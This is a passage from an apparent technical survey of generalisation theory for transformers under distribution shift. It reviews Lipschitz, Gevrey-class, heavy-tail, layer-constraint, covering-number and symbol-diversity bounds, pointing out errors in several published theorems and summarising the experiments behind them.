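$$r_B = \frac{D\sqrt{|\mathcal{Z}|}}{2\sqrt B} + D\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2B}}$$

of the true law. The weights with the lowest empirical loss then have a true loss at most $2\Lambda r_B$ above the best achievable on the grid. A further term covers the rounding when they return to the original model.

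The dependence on $B$ is explicit, but the grid is very large. For sequences of four tokens with four possible values each, and probabilities in multiples of 1/4, $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is about 15 million. Bringing $r_B$ down to 1% of $D$ would take about 38 billion training pairs, before multiplying by $2\Lambda$. The theorem also requires an exact minimiser, which Akman and colleagues compute by dynamic programming instead of gradient descent.

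The same constant $\Lambda$ applies to robust training, which chooses the weights that minimise the worst loss over all distributions within a distance $r$ of the sample. This worst loss exceeds the ordinary training loss by at most $\Lambda r$, and it is an upper bound on the test loss if the test distribution is within that distance. Akman and colleagues prove that these robust weights satisfy the same generalisation bounds as weights that minimise the ordinary training loss. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues instead train the model so that each layer reduces the loss, and their bound also has a distance term.

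### A claim of much faster decay

Wang, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, claim a much stronger bound for training and test laws with disjoint supports. A Gevrey class of order $s \ge 1$ consists of smooth functions whose $k$-th derivatives grow no faster than $C R^k (k!)^s$. Transformers with smooth activations belong to such a class. For a model $F$, a target $G$ with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda_G$, a training-law error of at most $\varepsilon$ and a Wasserstein distance $d$, the published theorem is

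$$\mathbb{E}_Q\|F-G\|^2 \le 6A^2\exp\!\Big(-C\,d^{-1/(s+1)}\log\frac1d\Big) + 3\varepsilon + 3\Lambda_G^2d^2 .$$

The exponential term shrinks faster than any power of $d$, so small shifts would cost almost nothing beyond the target's own variation.

The theorem is false. If $F(x) = x$ and $G(x) = 0$, with all training data at 0 and all test data at $d$, then $\varepsilon$ and $\Lambda_G$ are both 0, but the true error is $d^2$, which is larger than the exponential term for small $d$, whatever the constants $A$ and $C$ are. The mistake is in a lemma that bounds $F(x)-F(y)$ by the remainder of a Taylor series and omits the lower-order terms, including the linear one, so only a constant function could satisfy it on an interval.

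An ordinary Lipschitz argument gives a valid replacement. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda_F$ and all the data lie in a set of diameter $D$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\|F-G\|^2 \le 3\varepsilon + 3(\Lambda_F^2+\Lambda_G^2)\,D\,d .$$

This still applies when the supports are disjoint, but the penalty for a shift is proportional to $d$, and the bound again depends on the transformer's Lipschitz constant.

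Error grew with distance in the experiments. In one, the model had to compute the mean of four numbers and then square it. The numbers had fractional parts below 0.5 in training and at least 0.5 in testing, and the error increased as Wang and colleagues moved the test range upwards. In another, a GPT-2 model continued sequences generated from hidden parameters. Its error was small when they rescaled the parameters slightly and rose with larger changes, more steeply when they scaled the parameters up than when they scaled them down. Wang and colleagues drew theoretical curves over these results, but they chose the constants to show the shape of the bound, so the resemblance does not test the theorem.

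### Heavier tails in the training tasks

The bounds so far take the training distribution as given, but choosing a distribution with heavier tails can give a smaller bound under later shifts. In the example with a shift of 3, replacing the Gaussian training distribution with a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, reduces the factor $\chi^2+1$ from 8,103 to about 57, because the Student-t density falls like $1/\theta^4$, far more slowly than a Gaussian. With the same excess training loss, the shift term drops from 0.36 to 0.03.

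The same excess loss may be harder to reach, however. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyse both sides of this trade-off. For a test task $\theta^*$ and a prompt of $N$ examples, they consider the Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability of each task after reading the prompt. They measure its error by a Rényi divergence, which compares the data that a task from the posterior would generate with the data from $\theta^*$. Per example, and for a divergence of order $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the expected error is at most

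$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)N}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\Big(\frac{\log N}{N}\Big).$$

This bound does not depend on a distance between distributions, so it applies even to a single test task, where the chi-squared divergence is infinite. It requires only that the training density $\pi(\theta^*)$ be positive. For a Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, $\log(1/\pi(\theta^*))$ grows like $(\nu+1)\log|\theta^*|$. For a generalised normal distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|\theta/a|^\beta}$ with scale $a$, it grows like $|\theta^*|^\beta$.

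At $\theta^* = 10$, $\log(1/\pi(\theta^*))$ is about 51 for the standard Gaussian and 10 for the rescaled Student-t law. At $\theta^* = 2$, the Gaussian is slightly better (2.9 versus 3.7). The choice of law matters less in long prompts, because the bound's other term grows with $\log N$ and eventually dominates.

Heavy-tailed task distributions make it harder to learn from a limited number of tasks. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between population and empirical loss for $B$ training tasks. Their bound depends on $q$, the order of the task distribution's highest finite moment. When the permitted failure probability $\delta$ is below $Be^{-q}$, the bound is proportional to $\delta^{-1/q}/\sqrt B$. With 1,000 tasks and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor $\delta^{-1/q}$ is 10 for 3 degrees of freedom ($q=2$) and about 1.7 for 10 degrees of freedom ($q=9$), although other constants also depend on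 $q$. The bound also grows with the prompt length and with how strongly successive examples depend on each other.

Azizian and Hasan tested the trade-off by training transformers on linear regression with up to 64 examples per prompt. They drew the training task vectors from Student-t distributions with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom, or from a Gaussian, all with the same variance. The test tasks came from a Gaussian whose mean was shifted away from the training mean. With unlimited training tasks, lighter tails gave the lowest error for small shifts and heavier tails for large ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

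They found the same benefit of heavy tails under large shifts when the model had to predict the next value of a mean-reverting random process, again using generalised normal distributions with $\beta$ between 1 and 2.5. In a third experiment, on processes with long memory, cutting the training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when the dependence on past values was strong, but hardly changed it when the dependence was weak.

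The bound on the posterior applies to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which a trained transformer only approximates. The approximation is least certain on rare tasks, which contribute almost nothing to the training loss. A standard Gaussian produces a parameter above 5.03 about once in four million tasks, while the rescaled Student-t distribution produces one about once in 630. Heavy tails may therefore help a real transformer by supplying enough unusual tasks for training to correct its errors on them, an effect that the theorem leaves out.

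## Training every layer to reduce the loss

Lipschitz bounds depend on a constant that ordinary training doesn't control. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues instead train the transformer under the constraint that every layer reduces the average loss by a set fraction. They derive an error bound for any training distribution and any test distribution within a bounded distance of it. However, the layer constraints don't improve the part of the bound that depends on that distance. The better evidence for the method comes from experiments, mostly with added noise.

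### A constraint on each layer

Ordinary training computes the loss only from a network's final output. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model, in this way to classify film reviews, and measured the loss at intermediate layers by applying the same output classifier after every layer. The loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at layer 19.

Let $\Phi_l(X)$ be the output after layer $l$, $f$ the loss, and $F_l = \mathbb{E}_P[f(X,\Phi_l(X))]$ the population loss at that layer. The constrained problem is

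$$\min_\theta\; F_L \quad\text{subject to}\quad F_l \le (1-\alpha_l)\,F_{l-1}, \qquad l = 1,\dots,L,$$

with each $\alpha_l$ between 0 and 1. If every $\alpha_l$ is 0.2 and the loss starts at 1, it has to be at most 0.8 after one layer, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three.

The idea comes from Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro's *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023). They studied networks whose layers imitate the steps of an optimisation algorithm. With ordinary training, the middle layers of their ten-layer network made almost no progress towards the solution. When they constrained every layer except the first, the first layer moved away from the solution.

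### Training with multipliers

To handle the constraints, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues give each one a multiplier $\lambda_l \ge 0$, a price for violating it, and add the priced violations to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = F_L + \sum_{l=1}^L \lambda_l\big[F_l - (1-\alpha_l)F_{l-1}\big].$$

This function is the Lagrangian. Training looks for weights that minimise it and multipliers that maximise it, with sample averages $\hat F_l$ in place of $F_l$. For each batch of data, the algorithm does the following:

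1. Run the network and compute the average loss after every layer.
2. Take a gradient step on the weights $\theta$ to lower the Lagrangian.
3. Update each multiplier to $\max\{0,\ \lambda_l + \eta\,[\hat F_l - (1-\alpha_l)\hat F_{l-1}]\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

If $\alpha_l = 0.2$ and a layer lowers the loss only from 0.5 to 0.45, it misses its target of 0.4 by 0.05. With $\eta = 0.1$, its multiplier rises by 0.005. The multiplier falls when the loss after the layer is below its target.

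Training could satisfy a constraint by making the previous layer worse, because $F_{l-1}$ appears in the constraint with a minus sign. To prevent this, the first layer has to bring the loss below $(1-\alpha)f_0$, where $f_0$ is a fixed reference value. The constraints may also be impossible to satisfy, so the training problem allows a slack $u_l$ on each, with a penalty of $\frac\beta2\sum_l u_l^2$.

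The theory behind this algorithm comes from *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), which shows that replacing the averages in a constrained problem with sample averages can fail at any sample size. In the paper's example, there are two candidate models, with losses of 1/16 and 1/8. The better one satisfies two constraints with no room to spare. Sampling error almost surely makes it violate one of them, so the sample version of the problem selects the worse model. A method that permits small violations can avoid this.

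### The theorems and their error terms

Theorem 1 adapts the result of Chamon and colleagues to the layer constraints. Let $P^*$ be the optimal value of the constrained problem and $\hat D^*$ the value of the max-min problem on $B$ training examples. At a stationary point of the max-min problem,

$$|P^* - \hat D^*| \le C\nu + \rho\,\zeta(B,\delta), \qquad F_l - (1-\alpha_l)F_{l-1} \le \zeta(B,\delta),$$

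each with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\nu$ measures how far the network falls short of the functions it should be able to represent, $C$ is a Lipschitz constant, and $\rho$ is the size of the multipliers. More data reduce $\zeta$ but not $C\nu$. *AL-CoLe* (2025) uses a different, "augmented" Lagrangian for constrained learning, and proves under its own assumptions that enough samples make the gap arbitrarily small.

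Theorem 4 is the out-of-distribution guarantee. If all the $\alpha_l$ equal $\alpha$ and $Y_Q^*$ is the output of the best possible function for the test law $Q$, then

$$\lim_{l\to\infty}\min_{k\le l}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[f(X,\Phi_k(X)) - f(X,Y_Q^*)\big] \le \frac1\alpha\Big(\zeta(B,\delta) + C\tau + \frac{C\delta\nu}{1-\delta}\Big),$$

where $\tau = d(P,Q)+d(Q,P)$ adds the distances between the two laws in both directions. Theorem 2 is the same statement for $Q = P$, without the term $C\tau$.

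The theorem holds in the limit of infinite depth and bounds the best layer so far. A user normally takes the output of the last layer, and finding the best one would require labelled test data. A simpler argument gives a bound for the last layer at finite depth. Moving from $P$ to $Q$ changes the loss after each layer by at most $C$ times the distance, so the constraints still hold on $Q$ with an extra error:

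$$F_l^Q \le (1-\alpha)F_{l-1}^Q + \zeta + C\tau .$$

Each layer adds an error of $\zeta + C\tau$, and every later layer multiplies what came before by $1-\alpha$. Adding up the errors gives

$$F_L^Q \le (1-\alpha)^L F_0^Q + \frac{\zeta + C\tau}{\alpha},$$

with probability at least $1-L\delta$. Hadou and colleagues prove a similar last-layer bound for the training distribution, with the length of the gradient in place of the loss.

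This argument also avoids a gap in the published proof. That proof requires the trained network to be within $\nu$ of the best function whenever a constraint fails, but the assumptions guarantee only that some weights come that close, not that training finds them. If the trained network were that close at every layer, its excess loss would already be at most $C\nu$, and no further proof would be needed.

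### What the assumptions require

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The loss is bounded and changes by at most $C$ times the change in the output. |
| 2 | At each depth, the network can imitate any weighted average of such networks to within $\nu$. |
| 3 | The outputs come from a finite set, or from a closed and bounded one on which the constraints vary continuously. Given the target, no single input has positive probability. |
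| 4 | With probability $1-\delta$, the average loss on $B$ examples is within $\zeta(B,\delta)$ of the population loss at each layer, and $\zeta$ shrinks as $B$ grows. |
| 5 | Some weights satisfy every constraint with room to spare, on the population and on the sample. |
| 6 | The loss is Lipschitz in the output, and at any depth some weights bring the network within $\nu$ of any given function. |
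| 7 | Moving from $P$ to $Q$ changes the expected loss after each layer by at most $C$ times the distance. |

None of these assumptions specifies a particular distribution, but Assumption 3 excludes clean text because text is discrete. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, fixes this.

Assumption 4 accounts for the finite training set but gives no formula for $\zeta$. It must also hold for weights trained on the same sample, which in practice means it must hold for all weights at once. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many examples are enough.

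Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues acknowledge that Assumption 5 can fail. For example, noisy labels, or noise that permanently hides some detail in a video, might keep the loss from falling below 5% of its starting value. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the constraints then become impossible to satisfy at layer 14, where they require the loss to fall to $0.8^{14}$, or about 4.4%, of its starting value. At unlimited depth, no nonnegative loss can satisfy the constraints with a fixed margin. Allowing slack in the constraints solves the problem in training, but a slack of up to $u$ per layer adds $u/\alpha$ to the error bound, and Theorem 4 omits this term.

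In Assumption 7, $C$ depends on both the loss function's Lipschitz constant and the network's, because a layer's output changes with its input. Hadou and colleagues note that the Wasserstein distance satisfies a similar condition. That condition holds with the loss function's constant alone if the output stays fixed.

### What the constraints add to the bound

Assumption 7, applied to the last layer alone, gives $F_L^Q \le F_L + C\,d(Q,P)$, which has the same form as the ordinary Lipschitz bound and needs no layer constraints. If $d$ is symmetric and $\alpha = 0.2$, the shift term in Theorem 4 is $10\,Cd$, ten times the one here. A model trained in the ordinary way to the same loss, with the same $C$, has the same last-layer guarantee. The constraints could still help by reducing $C$, but no theorem shows that they do.

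*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a different change to the training problem, training on deliberately perturbed inputs, can asymptotically produce an optimally robust linear transformer, while standard training cannot. The proof assumes a named family of distributions, but the layer constraints don't require one.

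The two-layer regression model trained on variances 1 and 8 can reduce the training loss at every layer and still fail at other variances. If the first layer removes the error at variance 8 and the second removes it at variance 1, the average relative error falls from 1 to 0.38 and then to 0, which satisfies the constraints for any $\alpha$ up to 0.61. But at variance 4.5, the error falls to 0.19 after the first layer and then rises to 2.34. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that requiring descent at every covariance would force the two layers to be equal, but these constraints apply only to the average. The failure doesn't contradict Theorem 4, because the constant $C$ is large here.

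Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues did not evaluate any of the error terms for a trained model. A rough calculation suggests that the shift term would be too large to be useful. For a text of 100 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, raising the noise from 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations of the clean embeddings gives a Wasserstein distance roughly between 43 and 64 standard deviations. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $C$ would have to be below about 0.002 for the shift term to stay under 0.69, the loss of a two-class model that always assigns each class a probability of 50%.

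Even the values of $\alpha$ are uncertain. The published settings include 6.50 and 5.50 for two video models, which would require a negative loss if taken literally. For the language model Llama, with 32 layers and a starting loss of 12, the published value is 0.95. This is probably $1-\alpha$, because reducing the loss by 5% at each layer gives a plausible final loss of 2.3, while reducing it by 95% would give less than $10^{-40}$. If so, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the factor $1/\alpha$ is 20.

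### Noisy text

The main text experiments used two tasks. IMDb involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and MNLI involves classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings in training and tested at other noise levels. They summarised each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against noise. The plotted curves cover noise levels from 0 to 2 standard deviations of the clean embeddings, so a perfect score over that range would be 2.

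| Model and task | Training noise 0.8: constrained | Training noise 0.8: ordinary | Clean training: constrained | Clean training: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 1.828 | 1.719 | 1.797 | 1.651 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1.742 | 1.694 | 1.532 | 1.544 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 1.738 | 1.704 | 1.583 | 1.608 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 1.328 | 1.322 | 1.052 | 1.064 |

For RoBERTa on IMDb with training noise, the difference is about five percentage points of average accuracy. After training on clean text, the constrained model did worse in three of the four cases. The constraints made little difference to a third model, a small unrolled transformer trained from scratch.

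The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each constrained result is the best of five runs with different settings, while each ordinary result is the best of five random seeds with the same settings. A test of constraint strength avoids this problem. With RoBERTa on IMDb and three seeds per setting, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 increased accuracy at noise level 1.65 from 65% to over 75%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text.

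Nearly all these shifts add more of the same noise used in training, and none introduces a new task. The most realistic test replaced random characters and deleted random words. The constrained RoBERTa was more accurate at every level of this corruption, and it was also more robust to uniform noise.

Layers that reduce the loss on average may not reduce it on every input. In one constrained RoBERTa with $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss on individual reviews fell at only 70.8% of layer steps.

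Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, and had GPT-5 compare the answers of the constrained and ordinary versions. After adjusting for answer length, the constrained model won 50% of the comparisons with clean inputs and 69.93% at noise level 1.5. At that noise level, a win may show little more than that the answer was coherent. For example, when asked for the parts of a system that learns to play Atari games, the ordinary model repeated "monitor" and "mouse", while the constrained model wrote fluent sentences that did not list the parts.

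### Noisy video

In video denoising, the model has to recover clean frames from noisy ones. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues tested three architectures on three sets of surveillance video. At a training noise of 0.13, the constrained models did better under larger noise in five of the nine cases, about equally well in three and slightly worse in one. The constrained model had the lower average error in 74 of the 105 combinations of architecture, depth, dataset and training noise.

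The theory predicts that more layers help, but the results on depth are mixed. For DUST, an architecture designed for video, the error of constrained models trained on clean UCSD video fell from 19.2 with three layers to 17.5 with five and 14.4 with seven, while the error of the ordinary models stayed between 19.3 and 19.5. However, the constrained DUST models learned separate weights for each layer, while the ordinary ones shared one set across layers. Extra depth therefore gave only the constrained models more parameters, which may explain part of the improvement. The constrained unrolled transformer did better than the ordinary one in 14 of 15 comparisons with three layers, but in only nine with five layers and five with seven layers.

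Some constrained runs failed completely. With seven layers on the ShanghaiTech videos, three of the five constrained DUST models had errors above 130, compared with 13 to 19 for the ordinary models. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues attribute such failures to the multiplier algorithm not converging, and advise checking that the constraints hold at the end of training.

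## What a fixed training set can guarantee

The error bound for transformers trained with layer constraints includes a term $\zeta(B,\delta)$ for the finite training set but gives no formula for it. Learning theory supplies formulas that hold for every training distribution, provided the test data come from the same distribution. To cover test data from other distributions, a theorem must also assume something about what the training set contains. Researchers have found such conditions for simple tasks, such as copying a token or deciding whether two nodes of a graph are connected. Most of these conditions are easy to compute, but nearly all the theorems assume random sampling, and some assume unlimited data.

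### Prompts, tasks and passes over the data

"Finite sample" can refer to the number of prompts $B$ in an in-context learning training set, the number of examples $N$ in each prompt, or the number of distinct tasks, which may be much smaller than $B$ because prompts can share tasks.

When prompts share tasks, $B$ overstates how much the data reveal about new tasks. Suppose the loss of a fixed model has variance 1 across prompts, and half of that variance comes from differences between tasks. With 1,000 tasks and 1,000 prompts per task, the average loss over all the prompts has variance

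$$\frac{0.5}{1{,}000}+\frac{0.5}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0005 .$$

About 2,000 prompts, each with its own task, would estimate the population loss just as precisely as this million.

The guarantee also depends on whether training reuses prompts. If every optimisation step uses new prompts, the batch loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss, because the current weights don't depend on that batch. On a second pass through a fixed dataset, the weights already depend on the batch, so the estimate is no longer unbiased. Some finite-sample theorems avoid this problem by splitting the data. For example, *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with two gradient steps, each on its own sample.

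### Four sources of test error

Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights that training returns, and $\theta^\circ$ the weights with the lowest population loss that the architecture allows. The test loss then splits exactly into

$$L_Q(\tilde\theta) = \underbrace{L_P(\theta^\circ)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\hat L_B(\tilde\theta)-\hat L_B(\theta^\circ)}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{\big[L_P(\tilde\theta)-\hat L_B(\tilde\theta)\big]+\big[\hat L_B(\theta^\circ)-L_P(\theta^\circ)\big]}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{L_Q(\tilde\theta)-L_P(\tilde\theta)}_{\text{shift}} .$$

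A larger network can reduce the approximation term, which also includes any error from noisy labels. The optimisation term is zero or negative if training finds the lowest empirical loss. More data from $P$ reduces the sampling term.

Half of the sampling term is easy to bound because $\theta^\circ$ doesn't depend on the sample, so $\hat L_B(\theta^\circ)$ is an ordinary average whose error shrinks like $1/\sqrt B$. The other half is harder because the trained weights $\tilde\theta$ depend on the sample. For example, a network that memorised every training example would have zero empirical loss but could have a very high population loss. Proofs therefore bound $L_P-\hat L_B$ for all permitted weights at once, which is called uniform convergence.

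### Bounds for every data distribution

For $m$ fixed networks with losses between 0 and 1, and $B$ independent training examples, every one of the networks satisfies

$$|L_P-\hat L_B| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2B}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. An architecture allows infinitely many networks, so the proofs replace them with a finite cover, a set of networks such that every permitted network is within $\varepsilon$ of one in the set. The covering number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest such set. If its logarithm is 10,000 and $B$ is a million, the sampling error is about 0.07, plus a term for the rounding. Nothing in the bound depends on the shape of $P$.

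Trauger and Tewari (2024), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, removed the length of the input from such bounds. The best earlier bound based on the size of the weights, by Edelman and colleagues (2022), grew with the logarithm of that length. Trauger and Tewari consider the maps $x\mapsto Wx$, where $W$ is a $k\times d$ matrix whose absolute entries sum to at most $b_w$ and each token $x$ has length at most $b_x$. They prove that

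$$\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{b_x^2b_w^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log(2dk+1).$$

The proof covers the matrices themselves, not their outputs on particular tokens. If two matrices are close, their outputs are close on every token of bounded length, so the number of tokens doesn't matter. For one transformer layer, this gives a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt B$, up to logarithms.

Depth increases the required training set size much more. When all the relevant norms are bounded by 1, the logarithm of the covering number for $L$ layers contains a factor of $25^{L-1}$. For 12 layers this factor is about $2.4\times10^{15}$, and the bound is uninformative unless the training set is even larger.

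*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence by using the ranks $r_i$ of the weight matrices. It bounds the logarithm of the covering number by $\sum_i r_iC_i\log(b_i^2/\varepsilon^2)$, where the $C_i$ are constants and the products of norms appear only in the $b_i$. The products that grow with depth are therefore inside a logarithm, and $\log 25^{11}$ is only about 35. The paper also claims that the expected excess loss falls like $1/B$ instead of $1/\sqrt B$.

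The faster rate doesn't hold for every loss function the theorem allows. Suppose the input is always the same, the label is 1 with probability 0.5005 and $-1$ otherwise, and the loss is the absolute error. If the network can output any number between $-1$ and 1, its expected loss is lowest when it outputs 1. The empirical loss is lowest at whichever label is more common in the sample. In a sample of a million examples, $-1$ is more common about 16% of the time, and choosing it adds 0.002 to the expected loss. The expected excess loss is therefore about 0.0003, which is larger than the published bound of about 0.00013.

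The error arises because Li and colleagues' complexity measure averages over the labels before it measures fluctuations, which removes the label noise. Proofs of a $1/B$ rate usually assume that the variance of the excess loss is at most proportional to its mean. Li and colleagues set out to avoid this assumption, which the example violates. For squared error, a rate of $1/B$ up to logarithmic factors is standard when the architecture can represent the true average label.

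Their norm-based bound has a separate mistake. It takes the logarithm of a quantity that is already the logarithm of the covering number in Trauger and Tewari's theorem. Without the extra logarithm, the sampling term is proportional to $1/(B\varepsilon^2)$ and the rounding term to $\varepsilon$. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ then gives a rate of $B^{-1/3}$, which is slower than $1/\sqrt B$.

Li and colleagues also allow inputs of unbounded size. In the heavy-tailed case, the probability that an input is longer than $x$ falls like $x^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>2$. The proof shortens every input longer than a threshold $M$ to length $M$, which adds an error of order $M^{2-\beta}$. For one layer, the sampling error is of order $M/B$. Setting the two errors equal gives $M=B^{1/(\beta-1)}$ and the rate they state, $B^{-(\beta-2)/(\beta-1)}$, although they give a different threshold. The rate is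 $1/\sqrt B$ for $\beta=3$ and about $B^{-0.89}$ for $\beta=10$. These rates rely on the same argument as the $1/B$ claim, so they need the same extra assumption about the noise.

Uniform convergence bounds only the sampling term. In the earlier example of two rules that agree between 0 and 1, a learner can have zero empirical and population loss and still be wrong at $x=3$. When training error is small, a change-of-measure bound can also limit the error on a nearby test distribution, but the rate is slower. The bound of Ma and colleagues contains the square root of the excess training loss, so even a rate of $1/B$ in training becomes $1/\sqrt B$ after the shift.

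### How many tasks a training set needs

A model trained on unlimited prompts can still fail on new tasks if the prompts come from too few tasks. Suppose all training prompts for one-dimensional regression have a slope of either $-1$ or 1, and the labels are slightly noisy. The predictor with the lowest population loss determines which of the two slopes fits the prompt better. On a long test prompt with slope 0.5, it predicts with slope 1, so its error is as large as if it always answered 0. Ridge regression, which fits a line with a small penalty on large slopes, would predict with a slope close to 0.5.

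Kawata and colleagues cite experiments by Raventós and colleagues (2023) that varied the number of tasks in training prompts for linear regression. Below a threshold number of tasks, the transformer behaved like the optimal predictor for its training tasks and could not solve new ones. Above the threshold, its predictions on new tasks were close to those of ridge regression, which is optimal for a Gaussian distribution over all tasks. The training set still contained finitely many tasks, so memorising them would have given a lower population loss.

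In higher dimensions, memorised tasks are a poor substitute for a general method. With standard Gaussian tasks in eight dimensions, the squared distance from a new task to the closest of 1,000 training tasks is typically about a quarter of the new task's squared length. With a million training tasks, it is still about 4%. A transformer that solves new tasks almost perfectly after training on a few thousand must therefore be doing something other than looking up the nearest training task.

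No theorem predicts the threshold in these experiments. Having many training tasks also isn't enough, because the tasks have to vary in the right directions. Kwon and colleagues proved that a linear attention model trained only on tasks from a single subspace can't handle tasks outside it, however many training tasks it sees.

### Symbols that never occur in training

A task can also require a model to handle symbols that its training data don't contain. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks defined by templates, which are strings with placeholders called wildcards. The simplest task has the templates $\alpha\alpha$, labeled $+1$, and $\alpha\beta$, labeled $-1$. Replacing each wildcard with a different symbol produces training strings such as AA and AB. A model that has learned whether the two symbols match should label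 CC $+1$ and CD $-1$, even if C and D never appeared in its training data.

Their condition on the training distribution is a diversity number. Let $p_z(t)$ be the probability that symbol $t$ replaces one of the wildcards when the template is $z$. Then

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\max_{z,t}\,p_z(t)} .$$

A large $\rho$ means that no symbol is common in any template. Counting symbols in a dataset gives an estimate of $\rho$. In the eight strings AA, BB, CC, DD and AB, BC, CD, DA, each symbol occurs in one quarter of the "same" strings and half of the "different" strings, so $\rho$ is 2. If the "different" strings were AB, AC, AD and BA, A would occur in all of them and $\rho$ would be 1, the lowest possible value. With 200 equally likely symbols, $\rho$ is 100.

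For $n$ training strings, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the trained model $\hat f$ satisfies

$$|\hat f(x)-f_*(z)| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac1\rho}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta-e^{-cn}$, for any string $x$ that matches a template $z$ with correct label $f_*(z)$. No test distribution appears in the theorem. The two terms mean that more data are not enough if the same few symbols keep recurring. With 100 symbols of diversity, the second term is $0.1\,C$, but the theorem gives no value for $C$, which depends on the templates.

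The proof covers a one-layer transformer of infinite width in which training changes only the final layer and the other weights keep their random starting values. This training is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new string with every training string. For a fully connected network, the corresponding similarity depends only on the number of positions where the two strings match. CC and CD share no symbols with the training strings AA, BB and AB, so the network returns the same number for both. Since the correct labels are $+1$ and $-1$, its squared error is at least 1 on one of them. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks trained by standard methods fail at these tasks however large the training set is.

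Attention in a transformer compares the symbols within a string with each other, so the similarity between CC and AA differs from the similarity between CC and AB, even with random weights. When $\rho$ is high, most pairs of training strings share no symbols, so their similarity depends mainly on their templates. The prediction for a new string is then close to the average label of the training strings with the same template.

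Copying a new symbol is harder than classifying it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that when an attention-only model has to output its input symbol, and the embedding vectors have many dimensions, the loss on unseen symbols barely falls at the start of training. This is because training changes the weights only along the embeddings of symbols in the training set, and a new symbol's embedding is nearly orthogonal to all of them. The theorem covers only the start of training.

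They correct the failure by adding a trainable multiple of the identity matrix to the product of the value and output matrices in each attention head. A similar addition to the product of the key and query matrices cut the data needed for several template tasks about tenfold. Making both changes to GPT-2 added 288 parameters to its 117 million and lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64.00 to 60.46 on the Wikitext-2 text collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger Wikitext-103.

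### A positional shortcut and an induction head

A model can fail on sequences with an unfamiliar structure even when every symbol in them appeared in training. Kawata and colleagues train a one-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token appears twice. The model must output the token that followed the trigger's first appearance. Within each training sequence, the same number $\ell$ of irrelevant tokens precedes each appearance of the trigger, but $\ell$ varies between sequences.

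Two methods solve this task perfectly. An induction head finds the earlier copy of the trigger and outputs the token after it. A positional shortcut uses only the length of the sequence. With $\ell=3$, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is always at position 5. If a test sequence has one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five between the answer and the second trigger, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3, so the shortcut outputs the wrong token.

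Let $q_\ell$ be the probability of length $\ell$ in training. The max-sum ratio is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell} .$$

If every training sequence has $\ell=3$, then $R=1$. If $\ell$ is uniform on the lengths from 3 to 8, then $R$ is about 0.27.

Each length $\ell$ adds a separate link between two positions to the attention matrix, with a strength roughly proportional to $q_\ell/\ell$. All lengths strengthen the same induction mechanism, so its strength is proportional to the sum of these terms. With $m$ possible trigger tokens, each token receives only $1/m$ of that sum. Kawata and colleagues prove that if $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/m$, the trained model answers correctly on every sequence up to its maximum length, with any spacing. Above another threshold of the same order, it fails on some test sequences.

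Their finite-sample theorem gives the same result, with thresholds of the same order. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and up to constants and logarithms, it requires

$$\frac{V^3}{m^2}\Big(\sum_\ell\sqrt{q_\ell}\Big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{V^5}{m^2}\left(\frac{\sum_\ell\sqrt{q_\ell}}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}\right)^2$$

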